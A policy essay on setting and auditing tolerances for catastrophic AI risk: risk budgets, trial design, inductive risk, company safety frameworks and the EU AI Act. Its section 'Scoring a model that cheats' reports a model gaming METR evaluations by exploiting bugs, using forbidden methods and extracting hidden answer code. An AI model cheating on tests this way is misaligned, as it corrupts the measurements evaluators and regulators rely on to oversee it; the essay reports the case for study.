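To connect test scores with real harm, Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts what hacking task a model would have to perform to add 10 percentage points to a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large American company in the S&P 500. Developers would do most of this work before the final training run, because protection against theft takes a long time to build and commercial pressure grows as a release approaches. If a model reached a risk indicator's threshold and its safeguards could not meet the paired target, development would stop until they could.

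Other researchers have since studied the link between a model's abilities and harm. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method in which Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) identify the hardest steps in a cyberattack and estimate how much AI reduces the cost of those steps. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapt techniques from aerospace and nuclear safety, working forwards from a model's abilities and backwards from possible harms.

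It is still unclear how to add up risks from different domains. Companies mostly judge each risk separately, and Ziosi and colleagues find no agreement even on whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. But a tolerance that covers all AI systems has to be divided among domains, and a budget is the simplest way to do this.

### A worked risk budget

Campos and colleagues suggest treating a numerical tolerance as a budget of risk that developers can spend. The following example uses the limit from the illustrative remit, and sets aside the problem of measuring such a small risk. All its inputs are assumptions:

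1. **Tolerance.** The chance that AI contributes to an event killing more than 1,000 people must be at most 1 in 10,000 a year.
2. **Shares.** The regulator splits this equally among four risk domains and five developers. Each of the 20 shares is 5 in a million.
3. **Attempts.** In one domain, biological weapons, somebody makes one serious attempt a year using a given developer's model.
4. **Safeguards.** The model's safeguards stop 99.9 percent of attempts to get its help.

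The risk that the model adds is then

added risk = attempts per year × share not stopped × rise in chance of success

If there is one attempt a year and the safeguards stop 99.9 percent of attempts, the model may raise an unblocked attempt's chance of success by at most 0.000005 ÷ 0.001 = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points. If the safeguards stop only 99 percent of attempts, the limit falls to 0.05 percentage points. The limit depends just as much on other assumptions.

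| Assumptions | Share of the budget | Attempts stopped | Attempts per year | Permitted rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 in a million | 99.9% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weaker safeguards | 5 in a million | 99% | 1 | 0.05 |
| More attackers | 5 in a million | 99.9% | 10 | 0.05 |
| Ten developers | 2.5 in a million | 99.9% | 1 | 0.25 |
| Half the budget for biological weapons | 10 in a million | 99.9% | 1 | 1 |

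A tenfold increase in the number of attackers uses up the budget as quickly as a tenfold increase in the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. A developer can strengthen its safeguards, but it has little influence over how many people want to build a weapon. The safeguards could also fail suddenly. If somebody published a jailbreak that always worked, the permitted rise would fall to 0.0005 points.

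### What a trial could detect

To find out whether a model stays within 0.5 points, testers could give volunteers harmless tasks that require similar skills to building a weapon. One group would use the model and the other would not. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. The factor of 7.85 gives the trial a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. If 1 percent of volunteers succeed without the model, detecting a rise to 1.5 percent takes about 7,700 people per group. Detecting a rise to 1.05 percent takes about 640,000.

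Testing each step of an attack separately is much easier than testing the whole attack. Koessler and colleagues mention five steps in a biological attack: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Suppose an unaided attacker has a 40 percent chance of completing each step, given success at the earlier ones, and so a chance of 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent, of completing all five. A model that raises the chance at one step to 60 percent raises the overall chance by only about 0.5 percentage points. Testers could detect the rise from 40 to 60 percent at that step with about 95 people per group.

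But this only works if the model helps mostly with one step. A model that raised the chance of success at every step from 40 to about 43.3 percent would also add 0.5 percentage points to the overall chance, and a trial of any one step would need about 3,500 people per group to detect the increase. Testers also can't release a real weapon, so experts would have to estimate the success rate for at least that step.

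Weaker safeguards make the test of ability harder to run. If the safeguards stop only 99 percent of attempts, a rise in the success rate at one step from 40 to 42 percent uses up the whole share, and testers would need about 9,500 people per group to detect it.

Stronger safeguards are harder to verify. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 consecutive failed attacks to show with 95 percent confidence that safeguards stop at least 99.9 percent of attacks, compared with about 300 for 99 percent. Even 3,000 failures would prove little if the testers kept trying similar methods and a real attacker thought of a different one.

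The expert body would probably have to start from the smallest effect a trial can reliably detect. With 50 people per group, testers could reliably detect a rise in the success rate at one step from 40 to 67 percent, which adds about 0.7 percentage points overall. The regulator could set the capability threshold for that step at this level, but a model just below it would still need safeguards that stop about 99.93 percent of attempts. A small trial therefore has to be paired with stronger safeguards.

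### Who divides the budget?

The legislature in this example set only the total, and somebody else chose the equal split. That split gives a developer with a few thousand users the same allowance as one with hundreds of millions. If a sixth developer entered the market, each share would fall from 5 to about 4.2 in a million, and existing companies might have to strengthen their safeguards. If they kept their current shares instead, nothing would be left for the newcomer.

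The division of risk among domains also matters. For rocket launches, American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Koessler and colleagues cite the change to show that the total stayed about the same, since three times 30 is 90. But the new rule let the launch company, rather than the regulator, choose how to divide the risk. Debris could now account for nearly all of it, as long as the company reduced the other two.

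Campos and colleagues would let AI developers do something similar. A company that wanted to improve its model's coding could allocate more of its risk budget to cyberattacks, guided by expert advice on the expected benefits and the company's priorities. This seems reasonable within one company's share if harm is measured the same way for every risk. Letting companies or experts decide how much risk each company may create is harder to justify, because that decision determines who can compete and whose products reach the public.

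The equal split also leaves nothing for dangers outside the four domains or for developers the regulator can't control, although the remit's limit covers both. A safer budget would hold back a reserve. If it reserved a fifth, the original shares would fall to 4 in a million and the permitted rise would fall to 0.4 points.

A legislature could set the overall tolerance without voting on all 20 shares, and leave the detailed limits to a government decree, as in Dutch flood protection. Experts would calculate how each possible division would affect safeguards and competition, and ministers would choose a division and be accountable for it.

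### What companies' frameworks contain

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Risk tolerance makes up 35 percent of the second area, or just under 9 percent of the overall score. Most of the marks for tolerance depend on whether a company describes the harm it will not accept, attaches a probability to it, and expresses both severity and probability as numbers. The rest depend on how the company chose its tolerance.

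| Company | Overall score | Score on risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% |

None of the twelve companies stated a numerical probability of harm that it would accept. Some were fairly specific about severity. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Meta earned the highest score mainly by describing the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent. These definitions are compatible with almost any risk tolerance, since a company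 could use the same definition whether it accepted a yearly chance of harm of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

Cohere and NVIDIA came closer to discussing probability. Cohere rated the likelihood of various harms in words, from low to very high, and NVIDIA had a formula that multiplied likelihood, severity and observability, but neither used this to set a limit on the probability of harm. Eleven of the twelve companies scored zero for seeking outside views on how much risk was acceptable. The twelfth, Google DeepMind, scored 10 percent for referring to outside research and industry forums.

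The companies had not set the other numbers in the worked example either. None had a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50 percent, for connecting its capability thresholds to its safeguards, because it explained why it chose the security level for each threshold. But no company demonstrated that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated tolerance.

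The scores warrant some caution. SaferAI judged companies against its own demanding framework, and had helped G42 write the document it was assessing. It scored only what companies had published, so a company with good internal estimates could still score badly. It also checked that commitments existed without assessing their quality.

Companies revise these documents often, and the scores apply to the versions in force in 2025. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had covered AI that doubled the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. During the assessment, the company replaced it with one that referred only to "historical rates". In February 2026, after the scoring had ended, Anthropic issued a new policy that removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, and it published its reasons at length.

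### Why companies prefer capability thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum has argued for capability thresholds on the companies' behalf, on the grounds that nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably. Koessler and colleagues largely agree, and add that risk thresholds may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. In the worked example, a company that lowered its estimate from ten attempts a year to one could allow itself a model ten times as helpful to attackers. It would be harder to disguise a model's score on a test that outsiders could repeat.

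A company that uses a capability threshold still has to estimate risk. If it says that a model below the threshold is safe enough, it is assuming something about how many people will try to misuse the model and how often its safeguards will stop them. If it doesn't state those assumptions, it may set the threshold too strictly where there are few capable attackers and too loosely where there are many. Ziosi and colleagues add that safeguards are harder to justify when they are not tied to particular harms.

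Companies also attach different consequences to their thresholds. Meta treats some of its thresholds as a signal to stop development or withhold a model, while Anthropic and OpenAI mostly use theirs to trigger stronger safeguards. Two companies that agreed on a threshold could therefore respond differently to finding the same dangerous ability in their models.

The unreliability of risk estimates is a good reason not to let a single figure decide whether a company may release a model, but an expert body can still use the estimates to set the capability threshold and then base the release decision on test results. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate each step of an attack, which would make it harder to steer the overall estimate towards a convenient answer. The regulator may also need to make its own estimates.

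Published estimates could still seem more precise than they are, as Ziosi and colleagues warn about risk scores in general. A range would represent the uncertainty more accurately. If there could be anywhere from one to ten serious attempts a year, the permitted rise in the worked example would be between 0.05 and 0.5 points, and a regulator that had to plan for the worst credible case would use 0.05.

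## How technical choices change the tolerance

An expert body can change how much risk the public bears without changing the legal limit. Dutch assessment rules help determine which dikes pass a fixed flood limit, and testing rules likewise help determine which AI models pass a fixed risk limit. Philosophers of science call the underlying problem *inductive risk*, the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is that a model is below the risk threshold, and a regulator can err by clearing a dangerous model or by stopping a safe one.

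### How much proof is enough?

Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must first decide that the evidence is strong enough. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

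A numerical example shows how the standard of proof affects a risk limit. Suppose experts estimate before testing that a model has a 20 percent chance of exceeding the limit, and their test wrongly fails 5 percent of safe models. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would exceed the limit and 800 would not. Of the 800 safe models, 760 would pass.

| Dangerous models the test misses | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a model that passed exceeds the limit |
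|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| 20% | 40 | 760 | 5.0% |
| 40% | 80 | 760 | 9.5% |

The legal limit is the same in every row, but a regulator using the worst test would release four times as many dangerous models as one using the best. The experts' starting belief matters just as much. If they had put the chance that a model exceeds the limit at 50 percent instead of 20, a model that passed the best test would also have had a 9.5 percent chance of exceeding it.

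Whether 2.6 percent is low enough depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the chance that a model that passed exceeds the limit, and suppose that releasing a dangerous model is R times as bad as holding back a safe one. Release is then the better choice on average if

p × R < 1 − p

This holds at 2.6 percent if R is below 38, but at 9.5 percent only if R is below 9.5. Someone who thinks a dangerous release is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need a test that misses at most about 0.4 percent of dangerous models. Experts can estimate p, but R is a value judgment, like λ in central banking.

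Testers can unintentionally raise the miss rate. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will have. Small differences in how testers word a task can also change the result, and testers who examine only a model's outputs find fewer risks than those with deeper access.

An improvement to a test is purely technical if it reduces both kinds of error, as testing more people or running more attempts usually does. But with a fixed amount of evidence, moving the pass mark reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. According to Elabbar, a philosopher who studied climate assessments, philosophers generally agree that choosing a standard of proof requires values, but disagree about whether scientific assessors should keep one high standard or vary it by question. For an AI regulator, a single standard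 would be harder to relax for a favoured company, while a variable one would let the regulator require more proof where errors would be worse.

### Could experts report only probabilities?

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) accepted much of Rudner's reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and instead report how probable each one is, leaving other people to decide what to do.

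His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be surer that the vaccine is safe than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. A scientist who simply declares the batch safe or unsafe cannot serve both, and applying the stricter standard to everyone would be wrong for the vet. If the scientist instead reports the probability that the batch is free of live virus, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether it is high enough.

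An AI regulator faces similar situations. One company may want to offer a model to a few vetted laboratories, while another wants to publish the weights of a similar model. On Jeffrey's view, the experts would report that each has, say, a 5 percent chance of exceeding the limit, and the remit would state what chance is acceptable for each kind of release. This fits the division between goals and instruments well, and the reported probability would be more informative than a pass or a fail.

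Rudner had already answered a version of this proposal. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5 percent, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also conceded that his account did not resemble ordinary science, since textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability.

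Douglas (2000) gave a more practical reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She argued that scientists take inductive risks when they choose a method, classify data and interpret results, before anyone calculates a probability. The people who receive the final figure don't see these risks, so they cannot weigh them.

Douglas's main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that scientists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They had fed the chemical to rats for two years and then looked for liver tumours. Other pathologists later re-examined the same microscope slides, first for the Environmental Protection Agency and then for the paper industry. Douglas gives the number of female rats with tumours that each group counted:

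| Daily dose (nanograms per kg) | Dow Chemical, 1978 | For the EPA, 1980 | For the paper industry, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

All three counts showed a statistically significant increase in tumours at the two higher doses, so the pathologists agreed that there was a danger but disagreed about its size. After subtracting the rate among rats that received no dioxin, the increase at 10 nanograms was about 30, 35 or 16 percentage points, depending on the count. Maine relaxed its rules in response to the lowest count.

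Pathologists could produce these differences without dishonesty, just by treating doubtful growths differently. The seven pathologists of 1990 could not agree on how to classify the slides, so they voted. Hiding the doses from them would not have fully solved the problem, because they could still have recognized rats on the higher doses by other visible damage to the liver.

How countries interpreted the study mattered even more. Countries that assumed dioxin was harmless below some dose allowed about 100 times as much of it in the environment as countries that assumed no dose was completely safe, such as the United States. The study could not show which assumption was right, because a trial with 50 rats per dose cannot detect a 1 percent increase in cancer.

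Douglas shows that experts cannot avoid these judgments, but not that they must rely on their own values to make them. A legislature could use a risk assessment policy to tell them in advance which way to lean in doubtful cases.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg has extended the objection to the probabilities themselves. As Parker explains in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, Winsberg argues that climate probabilities come from computer models that many people built over decades. He says these people often had no decisive scientific reason to prefer one design to another, so their values influenced the result, and nobody can now work out by how much. Parker answers that convenience, rather than values, often decided which design they chose. For example, a team might add one physical process before another because it already had the computer code.

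Parker's point makes climate scientists look less political, but it would not reassure a legislature much. Testers who use a particular set of hacking tasks because no other set is ready have made no value judgment about cybercrime, but the tasks may still miss 40 percent of dangerous models.

How far experts can follow Jeffrey's advice therefore depends on the field. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* argues that it works where choices of method add little uncertainty and people are unlikely to manipulate or misunderstand the reported figures. AI testing does not yet meet the first condition, and the second is doubtful because companies have money at stake. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, goes further, concluding that scientific advisers must make value judgments for practical reasons. An AI regulator could still publish probabilities, but it would also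 have to publish the choices behind them.

### Scoring a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had a problem much like that of the pathologists. It was trying to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it has a 50% chance of completing. But Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbade. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

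METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. Its standard method, which counts cheating attempts as failures, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but this removed several of the most informative long tasks.

If a regulator had set a capability threshold at 40 hours, Sol would have been below it under the standard method and above it under the other two. At 11.3 hours, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

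Each rule has a reasonable argument for it. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work, so a company that wants to know how much useful programming the model can do should count cheating as failure. A regulator worried about hacking might count the theft as evidence of the ability it is looking for. The best rule depends on which harm the threshold is supposed to prevent.

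METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. That was probably sensible, but it means that expert judgment rather than the measured time horizon decided which side of the threshold the model was on.

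### Reading a wide interval

Even when testers agree on how to score every attempt, the result can be very uncertain. A randomised trial published in 2026 compared how well beginners performed biology laboratory tasks with and without help from mid-2025 AI models. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have made beginners somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

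In the earlier worked budget, an unaided attacker had about a 1 percent chance of success, and a model could add at most 0.5 percentage points. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the trial's ratio applied to the whole attack. A regulator could then read the result in at least three ways:

- **Statistical significance.** The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. The trial has not shown that the models help, so they pass.
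- **Best estimate.** A ratio of 1.4 raises the chance of success from 1 to 1.4 percent. The increase of 0.4 points is within the limit, so they pass again.
- **Highest credible estimate.** A ratio of 2.62 raises it by 1.62 points, more than three times the limit, so they fail.

If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40 percent chance that the true increase is above 0.5 points. A regulator that relied on the best estimate would accept that chance, although the published tolerance would look unchanged.

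The illustrative remit requires the third reading, but experts must still decide what counts as credible. If the trial's interval covers 95 percent of the probability, the upper end would be about 2.1 for an 80 percent interval and about 3.2 for a 99 percent interval. A trial with four times as many people would roughly halve the width of the interval on the logarithmic scale. If the best estimate stayed at 1.4, the upper end would still be about 1.9, so the models would fail again.

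### Who has to prove what?

The effect of uncertain evidence also depends on who bears the burden of proof. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, though it had not established that the model had done so. If the rule had required proof of danger, the same evidence would not have triggered the stricter safeguards.

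In the earlier example, a model that has passed the worst of the three tests has a 9.5 percent chance of exceeding the limit. If the regulator may intervene only when a model is more likely than not to exceed the limit, the developer can release it. If the developer must bring the chance below 5 percent, it has to add safeguards or find better evidence.

The burden of proof also affects how hard companies look for danger. A company that may release a model until somebody proves it dangerous benefits from weak tests, which are less likely to find anything, while a company that must rule danger out has a reason to improve its tests. But a "cannot rule out" standard can become too strict as models improve. Once a new model gets full marks on the available tests, those tests can no longer show that it is safe, and every later model will need the stricter safeguards until somebody builds a harder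 test. The trigger then depends as much on the quality of the tests as on the danger of the model.

METR's statement about Sol falls between these two standards. METR said it did not believe the model met the Critical threshold, which is a weaker claim than having ruled it out. It could hardly have ruled it out from the time horizon alone, because the interval reached 11,400 hours under one scoring rule. Experts can reasonably use either standard, so a legislature that wants a particular burden of proof has to write it into the remit.

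### Compared with what?

A tolerance for marginal risk limits only the risk a model adds to a baseline, so whoever chooses the baseline can change the result without changing the limit. If the baseline is a company's last model or a rival's, total risk can keep growing even though no single comparison shows it. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" dynamic.

European transport regulators also use a comparison, but with a safer baseline. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. This can work for railways because people have used the existing systems for years and regulators know how often they fail. But a rival's AI model may have been on sale for only a few weeks, and perhaps no public authority has ever judged its risk acceptable.

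Comparisons with rivals can also be circular. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models, and an attacker needs only one of them. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds almost no risk, because the attacker could use the other one. Both models then stay on the market, even if together they create ten times the tolerated risk. If either company withdrew its model, the other model's marginal risk would rise to the full amount.

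Anthropic's February 2026 policy made a similar comparison part of the company's decision whether to pause. The company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and would not necessarily pause over inadequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The same model with the same safeguards could therefore lead to a pause in one year but not in another, depending on what other companies had built.

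There is a serious argument for the change when a company cannot control its competitors. If one of them already offers an equally dangerous model, a pause may prevent little harm and may leave less careful companies in front. A regulator with authority over all the companies can restrict them all, so it has much less reason to treat one company's risk as an excuse for another's. The excuse is stronger where foreign developers are outside the regulator's control, and a legislature would have to say whether it counts.

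### The Delaney clause

One way to prevent experts from loosening a risk tolerance is to set it at zero. The US Congress tried this in 1958 with the Delaney clause, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The clause appeared to leave experts no room to decide how much risk was acceptable.

But how strict a zero limit is depends on what chemists can detect. Over the following decades, laboratories went from detecting some residues at a few parts per million to detecting them at parts per billion or less. One part per billion is a thousandth of one part per million. Food that had passed testing could now be illegal, even though it was no more dangerous and Congress had not voted on any change.

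The Food and Drug Administration tried to restore some tolerance by approving two dyes whose lifetime cancer risks it estimated at no more than 1 in 9 million and 1 in 19 billion. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court rejected the approvals because the version of the Delaney Clause that covered colourings allowed no exception for trivial risks. In 1996 Congress itself exempted pesticide residues from the clause and required a reasonable certainty of no harm instead.

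A ban on AI models that give any help with weapons would work the same way. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. If testers make 100 attempts, it has a 99 percent chance of passing. If they make 30,000, it has a 95 percent chance of failing. Under a law that allows no dangerous answers, the testers therefore set the actual tolerance when they choose the number of attempts. A legislature could avoid this by stating the highest acceptable rate of dangerous answers and how confident the testers must be that the model's rate is below it.

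### What a parliament could audit

Rudner thought scientists would become more objective if they were precise about their value judgments. A parliament could ask an expert body for the same precision by requiring it to publish three things each year.

The body would estimate how often its tests miss dangerous models and how often they stop safe ones. Nobody can count missed catastrophes, but testers can check whether their methods find an ability they already know a model has. They can also have two teams score the same attempts separately, then publish how often the teams disagree.

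**Sensitivity tables** show how a verdict would change under other defensible assumptions. The following table uses the earlier test, which misses 10 percent of dangerous models, and assumes that the remit allows release only if the chance of excess is below 5 percent.

| Change in assumptions | Chance that the model exceeds the limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | Release |
| Test wrongly fails 20% of safe models, not 5% | 3.0% | Release |
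| Starting belief is 30%, not 20% | 4.3% | Release |
| Test misses 18% of dangerous models, not 10% | 4.5% | Release |
| Both of the previous two changes | 7.5% | Hold back |
| Test misses 40% of dangerous models | 9.5% | Hold back |

The body would keep a register of its judgment calls, recording for each important choice what it chose, what else it considered, who decided, and how the alternatives would have affected the verdict. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar practice in risk management, where a register lists the risks an organisation has identified. They add that it should record assumptions, methods and changes over time. A parliament could then notice if a series of small changes had all made it easier for models to pass.

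The body would also need a legal right to publish. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post about it. METR said the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not alter its conclusions. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

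One objection is that the register would overwhelm legislators. The Red Book found 38 points of judgment in two steps of a chemical assessment. If an AI assessment had 20 such points in each of four risk domains, and the regulator assessed ten models a year, the register would gain 800 entries annually. Few legislators would read them, and a regulator could hide an important choice among hundreds of trivial ones.

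Sensitivity tables can make the task smaller. In the example, the false alarm rate hardly matters, so a committee could ignore it and ask about the starting belief and the miss rate. The regulator could publish the full register for specialists and send legislators only the choices that would reverse a verdict. It would also have to test combinations, because two changes that don't reverse the verdict separately can reverse it together. Outside scientists should be able to add alternatives to the table, since experts who select every alternative themselves could leave out an inconvenient one.

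Even with a short list, some legislators would be tempted to argue about a particular company's model instead of the general rule. A parliament could reduce this danger by holding the audit at a fixed time each year and applying any new instructions only to later assessments. Its members would still need their own technical staff to judge whether a 10 percent miss rate was believable, and those staff would also be making judgment calls.

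## How the European Union divides the decisions

The EU treaties set a constitutional rule that only the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, may decide the essential elements of any area. Separate court rulings limit what EU agencies may decide. The AI Act of 2024, which Parliament and the Council amended in July 2026, is detailed enough to test the constitutional rule on. It divides decisions among the legislators, the European Commission, outside experts and AI companies.

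### What legislators must decide themselves

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament and the Council delegate rule-making to the Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission may supplement or amend only "non-essential elements" of a law. The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of the delegated power, and it may let Parliament or the Council block the Commission's rules or revoke the power.

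The treaty does not define an essential element, so the Court of Justice has had to. Its leading case, *Parliament v Council* (2012), concerned sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. The Council had adopted rules on when border guards could stop and search a ship and where they should take people they rescued. It used a power to add practical detail to the Schengen Borders Code, so Parliament had not voted on the rules as legislation. The Court annulled the rules, holding that giving guards such powers was a political choice, because it required "the conflicting interests at issue to be weighed up", and that the rules affected fundamental rights so much that the legislature had to be involved. The case arose under an older procedure, but the Court has since applied the same reasoning to Article 290.

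On this test, a tolerance for catastrophic risk looks like an essential element, because whoever sets it has to weigh safety against the benefits of AI and the cost of precautions.

The Court has also found an essential element in the technical rules for testing vacuum cleaners. An EU directive required labels to inform buyers about energy consumption "during use". The Commission's delegated rules based the label on tests with an empty dust container, although some cleaners lose suction as they fill up. Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, sued. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that the Commission could not disregard the requirement to reflect actual use, and the General Court annulled the rules the next year. If an AI law required tests to reflect what determined attackers can do, a company or a government could use the same argument to challenge a delegated rule that allowed testers only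 one attempt per task.

### The limits on agencies

The rule on delegating powers to EU agencies comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill and won. The Court held that an EU institution could delegate clearly defined executive powers, but not discretion wide enough to permit "the execution of actual economic policy", because that would move responsibility to a body that the treaty had not made responsible.

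In 2014 the Court relaxed this a little. Britain had challenged the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, to ban short selling in an emergency. The Court upheld the power because the legislation specified when ESMA could act, whom it had to consult and how long a ban could last. For example, ESMA could act only if there was a threat to financial markets or financial stability, and each ban expired after three months unless ESMA renewed it.

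An EU agency for AI could therefore probably have the power to suspend a model's release under conditions the legislature had specified. It is much less likely that the agency could decide how much catastrophic risk Europeans should bear. Meroni supports the division between goals and instruments, and may even be stricter than the division requires, since choosing tests and thresholds also involves wide discretion. The European Central Bank has more freedom than these cases would allow an ordinary agency because the treaty created its powers.

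The AI Act avoids the problem by not creating an independent agency. It gives the main technical tasks to an AI Office, which it defines as a function of the Commission. The Act treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, whose members national governments nominate and Parliament approves. Meroni does not restrict the Commission the way it restricts an agency, but the arrangement means that the EU has not made the separation between political officials and expert regulators that Britain made when it gave the Bank of England control of interest rates.

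### Who decides what under the AI Act

The table below covers *general-purpose* models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Extra obligations apply to those with *systemic risk*, roughly the most advanced ones.

| Decision | Who makes it | Article |
|---|---|---|
| What systemic risk means | Parliament and Council | 3(65) |
| How much training computation triggers the presumption that a model belongs to the group | Parliament and Council; the Commission may amend it | 51(2)–(3) |
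| Whether a model belongs despite using less computation | Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel | 51(1), 52(4) |
| Whether a company has rebutted the presumption | Commission | 52(2)–(3) |
| What companies must do about systemic risk | Parliament and Council, in general terms | 55(1) |
| How companies can show that they comply | Experts and others draft a code of practice; the Commission assesses it | 56 |
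| Whether to impose common rules if the code is inadequate | Commission | 56(9) |
| Whether to demand information or evaluate a model | Commission | 91, 92 |
| Whether to require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Commission | 93 |
| Whether to impose a fine, and how large | Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 101 |

The 2026 amendments, known as the Omnibus, changed little of this. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the definition of systemic risk, the presumption and the Commission's power to amend it are unchanged from 2024. The main change removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice and give it general validity throughout the EU. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains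 that codes have too little legal effect to need this, since following one does not create a legal presumption that a company complies. The Commission must still assess whether a code is adequate, after considering the opinion of a board of member states.

The legislators defined systemic risk broadly. Such a risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities" and significantly affect the EU market, either through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act also defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but gives no number for either.

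High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A model overtaken by competitors could stop meeting the legal definition while remaining just as useful to someone building a weapon. The Commission could still designate it if its capabilities or impact were equivalent under a separate list of criteria.

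The presumption is easier to apply. It covers any model whose training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A common rule of thumb estimates this total by multiplying a model's parameters (its adjustable values) by the tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.02 × 10²⁵ and would be covered, although the two models would be almost equally dangerous.

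The Commission can raise or lower this threshold by delegated act to keep it in line with the state of the art. If it raised the threshold tenfold, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, even though the Act's definition of systemic risk had not changed. By delegating this power, the legislators treated the threshold as non-essential, but it largely determines which companies have to manage systemic risk. The delegation is defensible as long as the Commission adjusts the threshold only because the relation between computation and capability has changed. If the Commission raised it to help European companies catch up, it would be changing how much risk the law tolerates.

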